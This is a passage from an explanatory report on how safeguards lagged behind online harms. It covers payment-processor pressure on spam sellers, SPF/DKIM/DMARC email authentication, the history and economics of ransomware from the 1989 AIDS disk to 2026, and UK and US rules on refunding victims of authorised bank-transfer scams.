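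Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and the Caribbean islands of St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. A spammer could buy a new web address for less than a dollar and rent a server for $30 a month, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to open, and few banks would accept spam-advertised sellers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse payments to the banks on a list, which investigators could update through test purchases faster than sellers could find new banks.

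Card networks and brand owners tried to get sellers' bank accounts closed. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines for banks that broke them. A brand owner could now buy a fake product, identify the seller's bank from the payment, and complain to the card network, which would press the bank to close the account. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) found that an account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

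The effect on sellers of counterfeit software was severe. Microsoft began complaining about their accounts in November 2011. Savage, one of the researchers, collected notices from that month in which sellers told their advertisers that a bank had frozen their money or stopped working with them (Savage, 2013). One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade.

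Online pharmacies coped better. They telephoned new customers or demanded copies of identity documents to screen out investigators. This drove away real buyers too, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders now went through. McCoy and colleagues' figures also suggest that complaints mostly forced sellers to switch banks. When an account closed after a complaint, the seller's next sale went through a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 45% when an account closed without one. The share of sellers with no further successful sales was only slightly higher after a complaint, at 21% against 18%. Switching was still expensive, because the old bank often kept more than $1 million it had held back to cover refunds.

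It is harder to say whether this reduced spam. Spam's share of email dropped from about 89% in 2010 to 75% in 2011, but Microsoft's complaints began only late in 2011. SpamIt, a large pharmacy programme, closed in late 2010, and Microsoft and US marshals shut down the control servers of Rustock, then the biggest spam botnet, in March 2011. Those two events fit the timing of the drop better, though payment pressure may have helped keep spam from recovering as it had after McColo.

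### How a mail server checks the sender

Email's original design lets anyone write any address in the "From" line, like a false return address on an envelope. Three standards now let a receiving server check that address: SPF (Sender Policy Framework), DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). All three rely on the domain name system, a public directory where the owner of a domain such as "bank.example" can publish information about it.

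Suppose a bank with that domain emails a customer.

1. The bank has already published a list of the servers that may send its mail. The customer's provider compares the sending server with the list. This is SPF.
2. The bank's server has added a digital signature to the message, using a secret key. The provider gets the matching public key from the directory and checks the signature, which shows that the signing domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. This is DKIM.
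3. The provider checks that at least one of these tests passed *for the domain in the "From" line*. This is the main contribution of DMARC. SPF on its own checks a hidden return address, so a fraudster could pass it with a domain of their own while the customer saw the bank's name.
4. If neither test passed for the bank's domain, the provider looks up what the bank wants done with such messages. The bank can ask providers to deliver them as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.
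5. The provider sends the bank regular reports of messages that used its name, including any that failed.

A fraudster who puts "bank.example" in the "From" line now fails at step 3. But the fraudster can still register "bank-example-security.example", set up all three standards correctly and pass every test, because authentication shows which domain sent a message but not whether its owner is honest. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists agent IDs among proposed safeguards for AI agents, and these would have the same limit.

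### Why providers waited until 2024 to require it

Engineers proposed SPF in 2003, finished the DKIM standard in 2007 and published DMARC in 2012. Gmail and Yahoo did not begin requiring all three from bulk senders until February 2024.

For most of that time, a provider that rejected unauthenticated mail would have blocked much of its customers' legitimate mail, and the customers would have blamed the provider. Senders had little reason to set up authentication while their mail arrived without it. Banks and merchants had likewise waited for each other to adopt SET.

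Authentication also broke some legitimate uses of email. A mailing list resends each message from its own server, often with a line added at the bottom, so SPF and DKIM can both fail. When Yahoo asked other providers in 2014 to reject mail from Yahoo addresses if it failed DMARC, many mailing lists stopped working properly.

The benefit also seemed modest, because spammers could authenticate their own domains and good filters already caught most spam. Providers used authentication as one of many clues.

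By 2023, many large senders already authenticated their mail, so requiring authentication would block less of the mail users wanted. A few companies had also come to run most consumer mailboxes, partly, as Reiley and Rao noted, because filtering spam is cheaper per user on a large scale. When Gmail and Yahoo announced their rules together, shops and newsletters had to comply, because losing access to both would have cut them off from too many customers and readers. The providers' bargaining power probably explains the timing better than technology does, since the last of the three standards was already 12 years old.

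The rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to a provider's users. These senders must authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025. Gmail was at first lenient with many violations but began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025. By the start of 2026, the three largest Western providers all required authentication before delivering bulk mail.

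Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024, a fall of 65%. EasyDMARC, which sells authentication services, found that the share of 1.8 million leading domains with a DMARC record rose from 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. However, fewer than 8% had a policy of asking providers to reject messages that fail DMARC checks. The providers' rules do not require this, so domain owners can comply with a policy that requests no action, which leaves much of the protection against impersonation unused.

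These numbers measure how far senders complied, and the evidence that users suffered less harm is weaker. Google said that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams early in the 2024 holiday season than a year before, but it had also just introduced new AI models to detect scams. Spam's share of email barely changed. Meanwhile, criminals had moved towards carefully targeted messages, often sent from hacked accounts. Messages from these accounts pass every authentication check. The FBI recorded $2.8 billion of losses in 2024 from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment.

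### Better inboxes and fewer ways to object

Gamba and colleagues agree that filtering has greatly improved ordinary users' inboxes, but they argue that users and small senders meanwhile lost their organised means of challenging how filtering works.

In the blocklist years, people argued publicly about who belonged on a list and why. The criteria were fairly open, a blocked sender could apply for removal, and an operator who disliked one list could switch to another. Large providers then moved the decision to classifiers they trained on private data, and senders get no explanation when these classifiers send a message to junk. M3AAWG, the industry's main forum for agreeing on good practice, restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings. A small business whose invoices go to customers' junk folders may have nobody to appeal to.

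An alternative explanation is that providers' classifiers were better at keeping up with spammers. Botnets sent constantly changing messages from millions of addresses, too many for volunteers with public lists to track, but a provider that saw billions of messages could keep up. Keeping the filtering criteria secret also helps, because a spammer who knows exactly what they are can write messages to satisfy them. On this view, users got a clean inbox in exchange for giving up a say in filtering that few had ever used.

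Gamba and colleagues accept that the arms race may explain the shift to classifiers, but they do not think it explains why the new system offers so few ways to object. They also say they cannot tell from their cases whether cleaner inboxes required this loss of recourse. The two accounts are largely compatible, because even in an arms race a provider could keep its classifier secret and still give blocked senders a reason and an independent appeal. But the study describes the loss through histories of institutions and does not measure it, so it is hard to tell how much influence ordinary users ever had. The 2024 rules complicate the picture a little, because they made large providers' expectations public, though senders had no vote on the rules.

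### When spam began to do harm and when filters caught up

Nobody has counted the money lost to spam each year, so the best measure of harm is how much spam users saw and complained about.

| Event | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning | 1975 | Postel's note on computers that could not refuse unwanted messages |
| Mass use | About 1997 | AOL alone passed 10 million members |
| First widespread losses | 1999 | In a Gartner survey of 13,000 email users, about 90% received spam at least once a week |
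| First effective safeguard | 2004 | Filtering at large providers; AOL members' spam complaints fell by roughly three-quarters in a year |

The safeguard lag was therefore about five years, and the warning came 24 years before the losses. The last date is the least certain, because AOL was reporting on its own success and its lawsuits against spammers under the new CAN-SPAM Act may have contributed to it. But spam was still growing as a share of all email, which suggests that filters helped more than the law did. A Pew Research Center survey also supports the date. In early 2005, 67% of American email users said spam made being online unpleasant or annoying, down from 77% a year earlier.

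If we counted all the spam that criminals sent, including what filters caught, the first effective safeguard would date to 2011 and the lag would increase to 12 years.

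## Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand money for the key. Many gangs now also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Two researchers described this kind of extortion in 1996, 17 years before it became a large criminal business, and recommended a defence that already existed.

### The AIDS disk and the 1996 warning

In December 1989 an American biologist, Joseph Popp, mailed about 20,000 floppy disks labelled "AIDS Information" to magazine subscribers, people on mailing lists and delegates to a World Health Organization conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *The first-ever ransomware dropped 35 years ago disguised as a floppy*. The disk held a quiz about the user's risk of infection. LSE Blogs reports that a few days later the computer displayed a message that its "software lease" had expired, with instructions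 to send $189 or $389 to a company in Panama.

Popp's program encrypted only file names, and it contained the key, which an expert could find. Tom's Hardware notes that two programmers soon wrote free tools to rescue victims. An Italian health organisation still lost ten years of research. Police arrested Popp, but a court found him unfit to stand trial.

Adam Young and Moti Yung presented a stronger version of the attack at a security conference in 1996. The malicious program contains a key that locks files, but the criminal keeps the separate key that unlocks them, so experts can't learn how to restore the files by taking the program apart. Young and Yung expected criminals to demand electronic money. They advised people to keep careful backups and to look for encryption software where it did not belong.

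In *Cryptovirology* (2017), Young and Yung recall that some people agreed the threat was real, but others said the attack achieved no more than wiping a disk, or that no victim would ever pay. A reviewer judged their 2004 book of "little practical use" to malware researchers. Young and Yung also accuse security companies of practising only "reactive security".

The sceptics were right for a while because, according to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*, criminals still lacked a way to communicate that was hard to monitor and a way to collect payments outside financial regulation. The anonymity network Tor provided the first in 2004, and Bitcoin provided the second from 2009. Many criminals used cruder programs called blockers between 2007 and 2010, the blockers' "golden years" according to Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga*. Blockers locked the screen but usually left the files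 intact.

CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, locked victims' files with strong encryption and typically demanded about $300 in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers within three days. The US Justice Department said that it had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014, and cited an estimate of $27 million in ransoms in the first two months. In mid-2014 police seized the network that spread it, and two security companies used a recovered copy of the gang's database to unlock victims' files for free. The database suggested that only 1.3% of victims had paid and that the gang had made about $3 million, so ransomware, like spam, could be profitable with a very low response rate.

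### Who would have paid for prevention

Card fraud cost cardholders little because the law made others refund them. Ransomware victims had no such protection. They bore the loss themselves if they had no backups, which should have given them a good reason to pay for some.

A hypothetical example shows why firms often didn't buy good backups. An accounting firm has a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $50,000, an average loss of $500 a year. Good backups cost $2,000 a year, so the firm goes without them. But the attack would also cost the firm's clients $300,000 in missed deadlines and lost records. With the clients' losses included, the average is $3,500 a year and the backups are worth buying, but the firm ignores those losses because it doesn't bear them.

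Software makers could have protected all their customers at a low cost per person, for example by automatically saving old versions of files. They had little financial reason to do so, because their licences generally disclaimed liability for lost data.

The warning was also easy to ignore because it came so early. Before 2013 the yearly chance of an attack was far below one in 100, so a firm that bought backups in 1997 purely because of Young and Yung's paper would have waited 16 years for the threat to become serious. But many people didn't make backups even though they also protect against fires and broken disks, so doubts about ransomware explain only part of the neglect.

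### WannaCry and the unused patch

Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began spreading through the same flaw without anyone having to open an attachment. It locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. Young and Yung blame organisations and individuals for not patching diligently enough.

Before the attack, the technology agency of Britain's National Health Service had told hospitals to install the patch. The attack still disrupted about a third of the trusts that run health services in England. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

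Carelessness only partly explains why hospitals put off updates. An update can break old medical software, restarting a machine takes it out of use, and only the manufacturer can update some scanners. A hospital faces these problems immediately but sees the benefit of updating only if an attack comes. Automatic updates remove much of the need for a decision. Windows 10 installed updates automatically by default and accounted for hardly any WannaCry infections, but this comparison overstates the benefit of automatic updates because WannaCry's attack code was not built to work on Windows 10.

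### Colonial Pipeline makes ransomware a public problem

Before 2021, governments mostly left victims to deal with ransomware themselves. After Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in Los Angeles paid a $17,000 ransom in 2016, California responded by making ransomware a specific crime, but the law did little to deter gangs abroad.

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered that a gang called DarkSide had encrypted some of its business systems. The gang had got in with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. Colonial shut down its pipeline for five days as a precaution and paid the gang about $4.4 million in bitcoin. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel.

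The ransom was modest for a company of that size, but the attack became a national priority because millions of people who had no dealings with Colonial could not rely on getting fuel. Within weeks the government required pipeline operators to report attacks, and the Justice Department gave ransomware investigations a priority similar to terrorism. The department also recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom. Bitcoin had made large-scale extortion practical, but Koven (2022), of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, told a Senate committee that its public record of transactions had helped investigators in this case.

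### From households to companies

CryptoLocker's victims were often households and small businesses. The security company Symantec found that consumers suffered most ransomware infections until 2017, but organisations suffered 81% of them in 2018. Consumer infections fell by more than 60% that year, based on Symantec's figures.

In October 2017, Microsoft added a Windows setting that lets only trusted programs change files in protected folders. Many online storage services also keep earlier versions of files, so a user can restore a copy from before an attack. Both measures should help, but the folder setting is off by default, so it probably does not explain much of the fall.

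A better explanation is that companies pay more. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by the negotiation firm Coveware, gives a median ransom of $150,000 among the firm's clients in the second quarter of 2026, about 500 times the usual CryptoLocker demand. Organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees made up 76% of the firm's cases. Ransomware now harms consumers mostly through attacks on organisations they depend on. In 2025, for example, an attack on the kidney dialysis company DaVita exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients.

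### Backups, insurers and police

An offline backup is a copy with no connection to the network, so an intruder who takes over the network cannot delete it. Gangs look for connected backups and destroy them first. A company with a good offline copy can rebuild its systems without buying a key, though this may still take weeks.

Gangs responded by stealing data as well as encrypting it, because a backup can't make stolen files secret again. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that in an early theft-only campaign in 2021, close to 25% of victims paid. Among Coveware's clients, the payment rate in theft-only cases had dropped to 15% by the second quarter of 2026.

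One reason is that victims have learned not to trust criminals' promises. In February 2024, police took over the systems of LockBit, then one of the largest gangs, and found stolen data that it had promised paying victims it would delete. Many advisers had assumed that LockBit would keep its word in order to protect its business. Coveware points out that nobody could have checked at the time whether it did.

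Cyber-insurers had a financial reason to improve their customers' security after paying many expensive claims in 2020 and 2021. The broker Marsh found that US cyber-insurance prices were 130% higher at the end of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers also began asking applicants for offline backups and a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had misstated its use of the second login check, and the company agreed to give up the policy.

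These conditions probably pushed some firms into buying protection they had put off. Their effect on losses is hard to measure because insured firms differ from uninsured ones. Insurers also tightened their terms just as publicity about Colonial was alarming firms generally. Insurance can also make it easier to pay a ransom. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that many clients of the security company GuidePoint have cyber-insurance, which can affect their decision to pay. The share that paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, but the second figure is only about six payments in 29 cases.

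The evidence for police action is stronger. American authorities disrupted the BlackCat gang in December 2023 and, with British police, disrupted LockBit two months later. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, links these operations to a drop in reported payments from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024.

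Reported incidents fell by only 2%, from 1,512 to 1,476, so the average payment per incident dropped by about a third. This could have happened because two gangs that collected unusually large ransoms were broken up, or because victims in general became less willing to pay. FinCEN's data come from banks' reports of suspicious activity and include some attempted payments, so they are not a full count.

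### Why payments fell while attacks rose

Chainalysis estimates ransom payments by identifying the gangs' cryptocurrency accounts. The table uses its revised yearly totals where they exist. The last column covers only the victims who hired Coveware.

| Year | Ransoms traced by Chainalysis | Share who paid, Chainalysis | Share who paid, Coveware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $220 million | – | 85% at the peak |
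| 2020 | $905 million | – | – |
| 2021 | $983 million | – | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | 79% | – |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72% | – |
| 2024 | $892 million | About 63% | 28% early in the year |
| 2025 | $820 million | 28% | 23% in the third quarter |

Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives the recent totals, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis' earlier payment rates. Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore* gives the 2019 peak in Coveware's rate, and Paganini's *Ransomware payments hit record low* (2025) gives the later figures. Coveware said its rate reached another record low in the second quarter of 2026.

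The totals usually rise as investigators identify more accounts. In May 2022, Koven counted $694 million for 2020 and $712 million for 2021, well below the later estimates. Chainalysis expects its 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million, so the apparent 8% fall from 2024 may become a small rise. A revision of that size would not erase the drop from 2023.

Ransomware payments fell in 2022, probably more because Russia's invasion of Ukraine divided and distracted gangs with members in both countries than because of any safeguard. Payments rose to their highest level yet in 2023.

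The payment rate reported by Chainalysis fell from 63% to 28% in a single year, which looks too steep a drop to reflect a change in victims' behaviour alone. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, but these claims come from websites where gangs name their victims. The security company Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs. Such claims make it look as though more victims are refusing to pay.

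Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average of the previous four years. Coveware's rate may be lower partly because its clients include victims of theft alone, who have less reason to pay, and partly because firms that hire a negotiator may differ from those that answer a survey. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* puts Coveware's theft-only rate in late 2025 at 19%, not far below its overall rate of 23%, so the move towards theft can't explain most of the fall from 85%. Better backups and distrust of gangs probably explain much of the rest, though no study separates their effects.

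Ransomware can do as much damage even when victims pay less in ransom. MGM Resorts refused to pay in 2023 and still estimated its losses at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, more than all the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026.

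Attacking has also become cheaper. The average price of access to a hacked organisation's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to a security company that Chainalysis consulted. Gangs can therefore make up for more victims refusing to pay by attacking more organisations, much as spammers responded to filters by sending more email.

### Reporting rules and payment bans

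Governments cannot easily tell which defences work when most victims don't report attacks. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law to the Colonial attack and to SolarWinds, an earlier espionage campaign. The law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA's proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

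These duties have not yet taken effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November, five and a half years after the Colonial attack. Many companies had asked for a narrower rule that fit better with other reporting duties.

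Britain plans to go further and ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on 3 December. Medium and large businesses will have to report attacks. The Cabinet Office calls the ban the first of its kind, though North Carolina and Florida passed narrower bans for public bodies in 2021 and 2022.

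A ban on ransom payments addresses a problem that individual victims cannot solve. Paying may be the cheapest choice for a hospital that has lost its records, but the money helps fund attacks on other hospitals. If criminals knew that no hospital could pay, they would have less reason to attack one. But gangs might attack anyway, leaving a hospital without working backups no quick way to recover.

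The British plan may not deter criminals, because they may not know which victims are barred from paying. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the plan covers. Gangs also tend to attack whoever has weak security, without first checking whether the victim is allowed to pay. The government has dropped an earlier proposal to make victims outside the ban notify officials before paying, which might have let officials block some payments.

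### The four dates

| Event | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning | 1996 | Young and Yung described the extortion and recommended backups |
| Mass use | About 2000 | Around half of American adults used the internet |
| First widespread losses | 2013 | CryptoLocker, which infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014 |
| First effective safeguard | 2024 (provisional) | Police disrupted two large gangs and more victims refused to pay; payments fell by more than a quarter and stayed well below their 2023 level in 2025 |

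The warning came 17 years before the widespread losses, and the safeguard lag was about 11 years. If the screen blockers count as the first widespread losses, those losses began in about 2010 and the lag was 14 years.

The 2024 date depends on measuring loss by ransom payments, which were chosen because they have the longest consistent record. If loss is measured instead by the number of organisations attacked, ransomware still has no effective safeguard and the lag has reached 13 years.

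## Bank transfers that victims are tricked into making

In a payment scam, the victim willingly sends money to a criminal, thinking it is going to a landlord, an online seller or their bank's fraud team. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud, and for years the law gave them little financial reason to prevent it.

### Why the law separates the two kinds of payment

A bank normally has to refund money that a thief sends from a customer's account, but not money the customer was tricked into sending, because in that case the customer gave the instruction. This rule also leaves each loss with whoever seems better placed to prevent it. Banks design the login and can look for strangers using it, while only customers know why they are paying someone.

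In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, limit what consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, the same cap as for credit cards. Waiting longer can raise the limit to $500, and a customer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the statement showing it can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

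Suppose a caller who claims to be from the bank tells a customer that her account is under attack. If she reads out a login code and the caller uses it to send $1,000, the bank has to refund her. The transfer is unauthorised because Regulation E's official commentary treats access obtained by fraud like access obtained by robbery. If the caller instead uses the same lie to persuade her to move the $1,000 to a "safe account" herself, she has authorised the transfer and Regulation E gives her no right to a refund.

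British law also treats unauthorised and authorised payments differently. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 unless the bank can show fraud or gross negligence. Fiona Philipp and her husband lost £700,000 in 2018 through payments she authorised after a fraudster convinced them that they were protecting their savings and helping investigators. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Barclays had to carry out her clear instructions promptly and had no duty to question whether the payments were wise.

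### Complaints, a voluntary code and name checks

In September 2016 Which? made a "super-complaint", a formal complaint that a regulator must answer, about how banks treated customers whom criminals had tricked into making transfers. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) replied that banks could do more and that nobody had good data on the problem. The industry then began publishing figures. In 2017 customers lost £236 million in about 44,000 cases, and banks returned roughly a quarter of it. Losses reached £354 million in 2018.

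Many large banks adopted a voluntary code in May 2019, promising to refund customers who had taken reasonable care. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, found that members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Other firms refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Members also interpreted the code differently, and The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* mentions complaints of a refund "lottery".

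The six largest banking groups introduced name checks, known as Confirmation of Payee, by mid-2020. Before then, banks sent transfers by account number and ignored the name. Now the customer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name typed matches the account. The customer sees a match, a close match or a warning that the name is wrong, and decides whether to continue.

A name check can expose a criminal who claims that an account belongs to the victim's solicitor. It doesn't help a buyer when a dishonest seller uses their real name, and a convincing caller can persuade a victim to ignore a warning. UK Finance's figures separate scams by type, which allows a rough test of the effect of name checks.

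| Year | All authorised payment scams | Purchase scams | Investment scams | Criminals posing as police or bank staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421m | £51m | £109m | £91m |
| 2021 | £583m | £64m | £172m | £137m |
| 2022 | £485m | £67m | £114m | £110m |
| 2023 | £460m | £86m | £108m | £79m |
| 2024 | £484m | £99m | £158m | £68m |
| 2025 | £576m | £118m | £222m | £56m |

Losses to scammers posing as police officers or bank staff have fallen by 60% since 2021, while losses to purchase scams have more than doubled since 2020. Name checks should produce roughly this pattern, and they probably helped reduce impersonation losses, but these figures can't show by how much. Impersonation losses rose by half in 2021, the first full year of the checks, and UK Finance credits the later fall to public campaigns and warnings during payment.

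### Mandatory refunds

On 7 October 2024, refunds became compulsory for most scam payments between British accounts. Suppose a man sends a £2,000 deposit to a fake car seller. If his bank holds back the £100 maximum it is allowed, it refunds him £1,900, normally within five business days, and then reclaims half of that, £950, from the bank where the criminal held the account.

The split gave receiving banks a new reason to act. Before that, they had usually paid nothing, although they were the ones who could see a new account collect money from strangers and empty within minutes.

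Banks can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule also doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or claims made more than 13 months after the payment. Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the planned limit was £415,000 until parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims.

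Frontier Economics compared scams in the year after the rule began with those in 2023. After allowing for a seasonal peak each summer, it found that the value of scams over Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers, was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116, so the fall wasn't simply due to people sending less money.

The rule covered every bank at once, which left no comparison group. Frontier Economics therefore looked at which banks improved most. The five that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the largest cut among the five that had received the least was 23%. This fits the theory that banks respond to liability, because the banks with the worst records had the most to lose. Some of the difference may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures in one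 period tend to look better in the next. But interviews also support the theory, as many banks said the rule had led them to hold suspicious payments and monitor incoming money more closely.

UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this, because they show losses rising by 19% in 2025. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it on the day of the payment. Victims of investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 came from scams that happened before the rule.

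That explanation fits 2026 less well. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised payment losses rose by another 22% in the first half of the year, to £316 million, and cases rose by 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice within weeks when nothing arrives. Some of the growth was in payments the refund rule doesn't cover, but the early fall in fraud may not have lasted.

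Some criminals have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from around £59 million to £153 million. Cryptocurrency scams were already growing before the rule, so the rule can't account for all of the increase in cryptocurrency losses.

These shifts affect whether the rule was worth its cost. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams not yet reported and subtracted £39 million on the assumption that the rule caused the whole rise in international scams. The result was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics left out victims' distress and assumed that fraud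 would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level.

Refunds improved more clearly. Banks returned 65% of scam losses after the rule began, up from 54%. Data from the PSR (2026) give a higher rate, 88%, because they count only claims that banks accept as eligible. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and banks accepted 301,500. Some of the others were ordinary disputes with sellers, but the 88% also leaves out any victim whose bank treated the claim as outside the rule.

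How victims are treated still depends on their bank. After the rule began, firms' refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they recorded claims differently. The PSR planned to consult formally on the rules in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

Banks complain that they pay for scams that start elsewhere. In early 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks, and each group accounted for a third of the money lost. Platforms and phone companies pay no share of the refunds, although a platform can remove a fake advert before anyone sees it.

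### Whether refunds make customers careless

A customer who expects a refund has less reason to check a seller. A dishonest customer could also send money to a friend, report a scam and share the refund. In Payment Expert (2026), Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, calls the British system "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system".

Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been too careless, and 0.5% because the bank had confirmed that the claim was false. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the PSR found no evidence of significant moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss.

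These rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure only what banks could prove. Banks told Frontier Economics that the carelessness test was hard to apply, and a few suspected that more claims were false than they could reject. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims for carelessness while others rejected none. Differences between the firms probably explain this gap better than differences between their customers.

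The number of scam payments is a better test of whether refunds made people careless. If they had made people much more careless, the number should have risen after October 2024, but it fell from about 39,600 a month in 2023 to 34,700. It rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams such as fake sales, where a little extra care might have helped. Criminals were also asking some victims for several small payments instead of one large one, which raises the count even if people are just as careful as before.

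Only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, so it could not have made most people less careful. The first year's data therefore can't show how customers will behave once they all expect refunds.

False claims would undermine the case for refunds only if they were far more common than banks can prove. Even at ten times the confirmed rate, they would make up only 5% of the money claimed. Ross Anderson's much older figures for American cash machines also suggested that false claims cost banks little. The British data therefore rule out a large, immediate rise in carelessness, but not a small or gradual one.

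### Zelle and the American approach

American banks launched Zelle in 2017 to compete with payment apps. It sends money between bank accounts within minutes, and the sender usually can't cancel a payment. Customers sent $119 billion through it in 2018 and more than $1 trillion in 2024. Seven large banks own the company that runs it, Early Warning Services.

In 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published figures from four banks whose customers had reported about 193,000 Zelle scams, worth $214 million, in 2021 and the first half of 2022. The three banks that gave full refund data had repaid victims in only about a tenth of cases. This was generally legal, because the customers had sent the money themselves.

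Under pressure from Congress, Zelle's member banks began refunding some victims of impostor scams in June 2023. Early Warning Services, the company that runs Zelle, later said that reports of fraud and scams fell by nearly half that year while payments grew by 28%. If that is right, a narrow voluntary refund policy worked quickly, but the figures come from the company itself and cover only one payment network.

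In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator that enforces Regulation E, sued Early Warning Services and three of its owners, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. It alleged that the three banks' customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years, and that the banks had let repeat offenders stay on the network and failed to investigate complaints properly. The defendants denied wrongdoing. In March 2025, under new leadership appointed by President Trump, the bureau dropped the case and cannot bring the same claims again. New York's attorney general sued Early Warning Services that August, making similar allegations.

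American victims of authorised scams therefore still depend mainly on their bank's goodwill, Zelle's limited promise or a state lawsuit to recover their money. Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*, told a Senate committee that losses reported to the FBI grew from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $20.87 billion in 2025. That total includes hacked accounts, cryptocurrency and business losses, so it is not comparable with the British figures. Like Britain before 2017, the United States still has no yearly count of scam transfers from every large bank.

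### When the customer has authorised software

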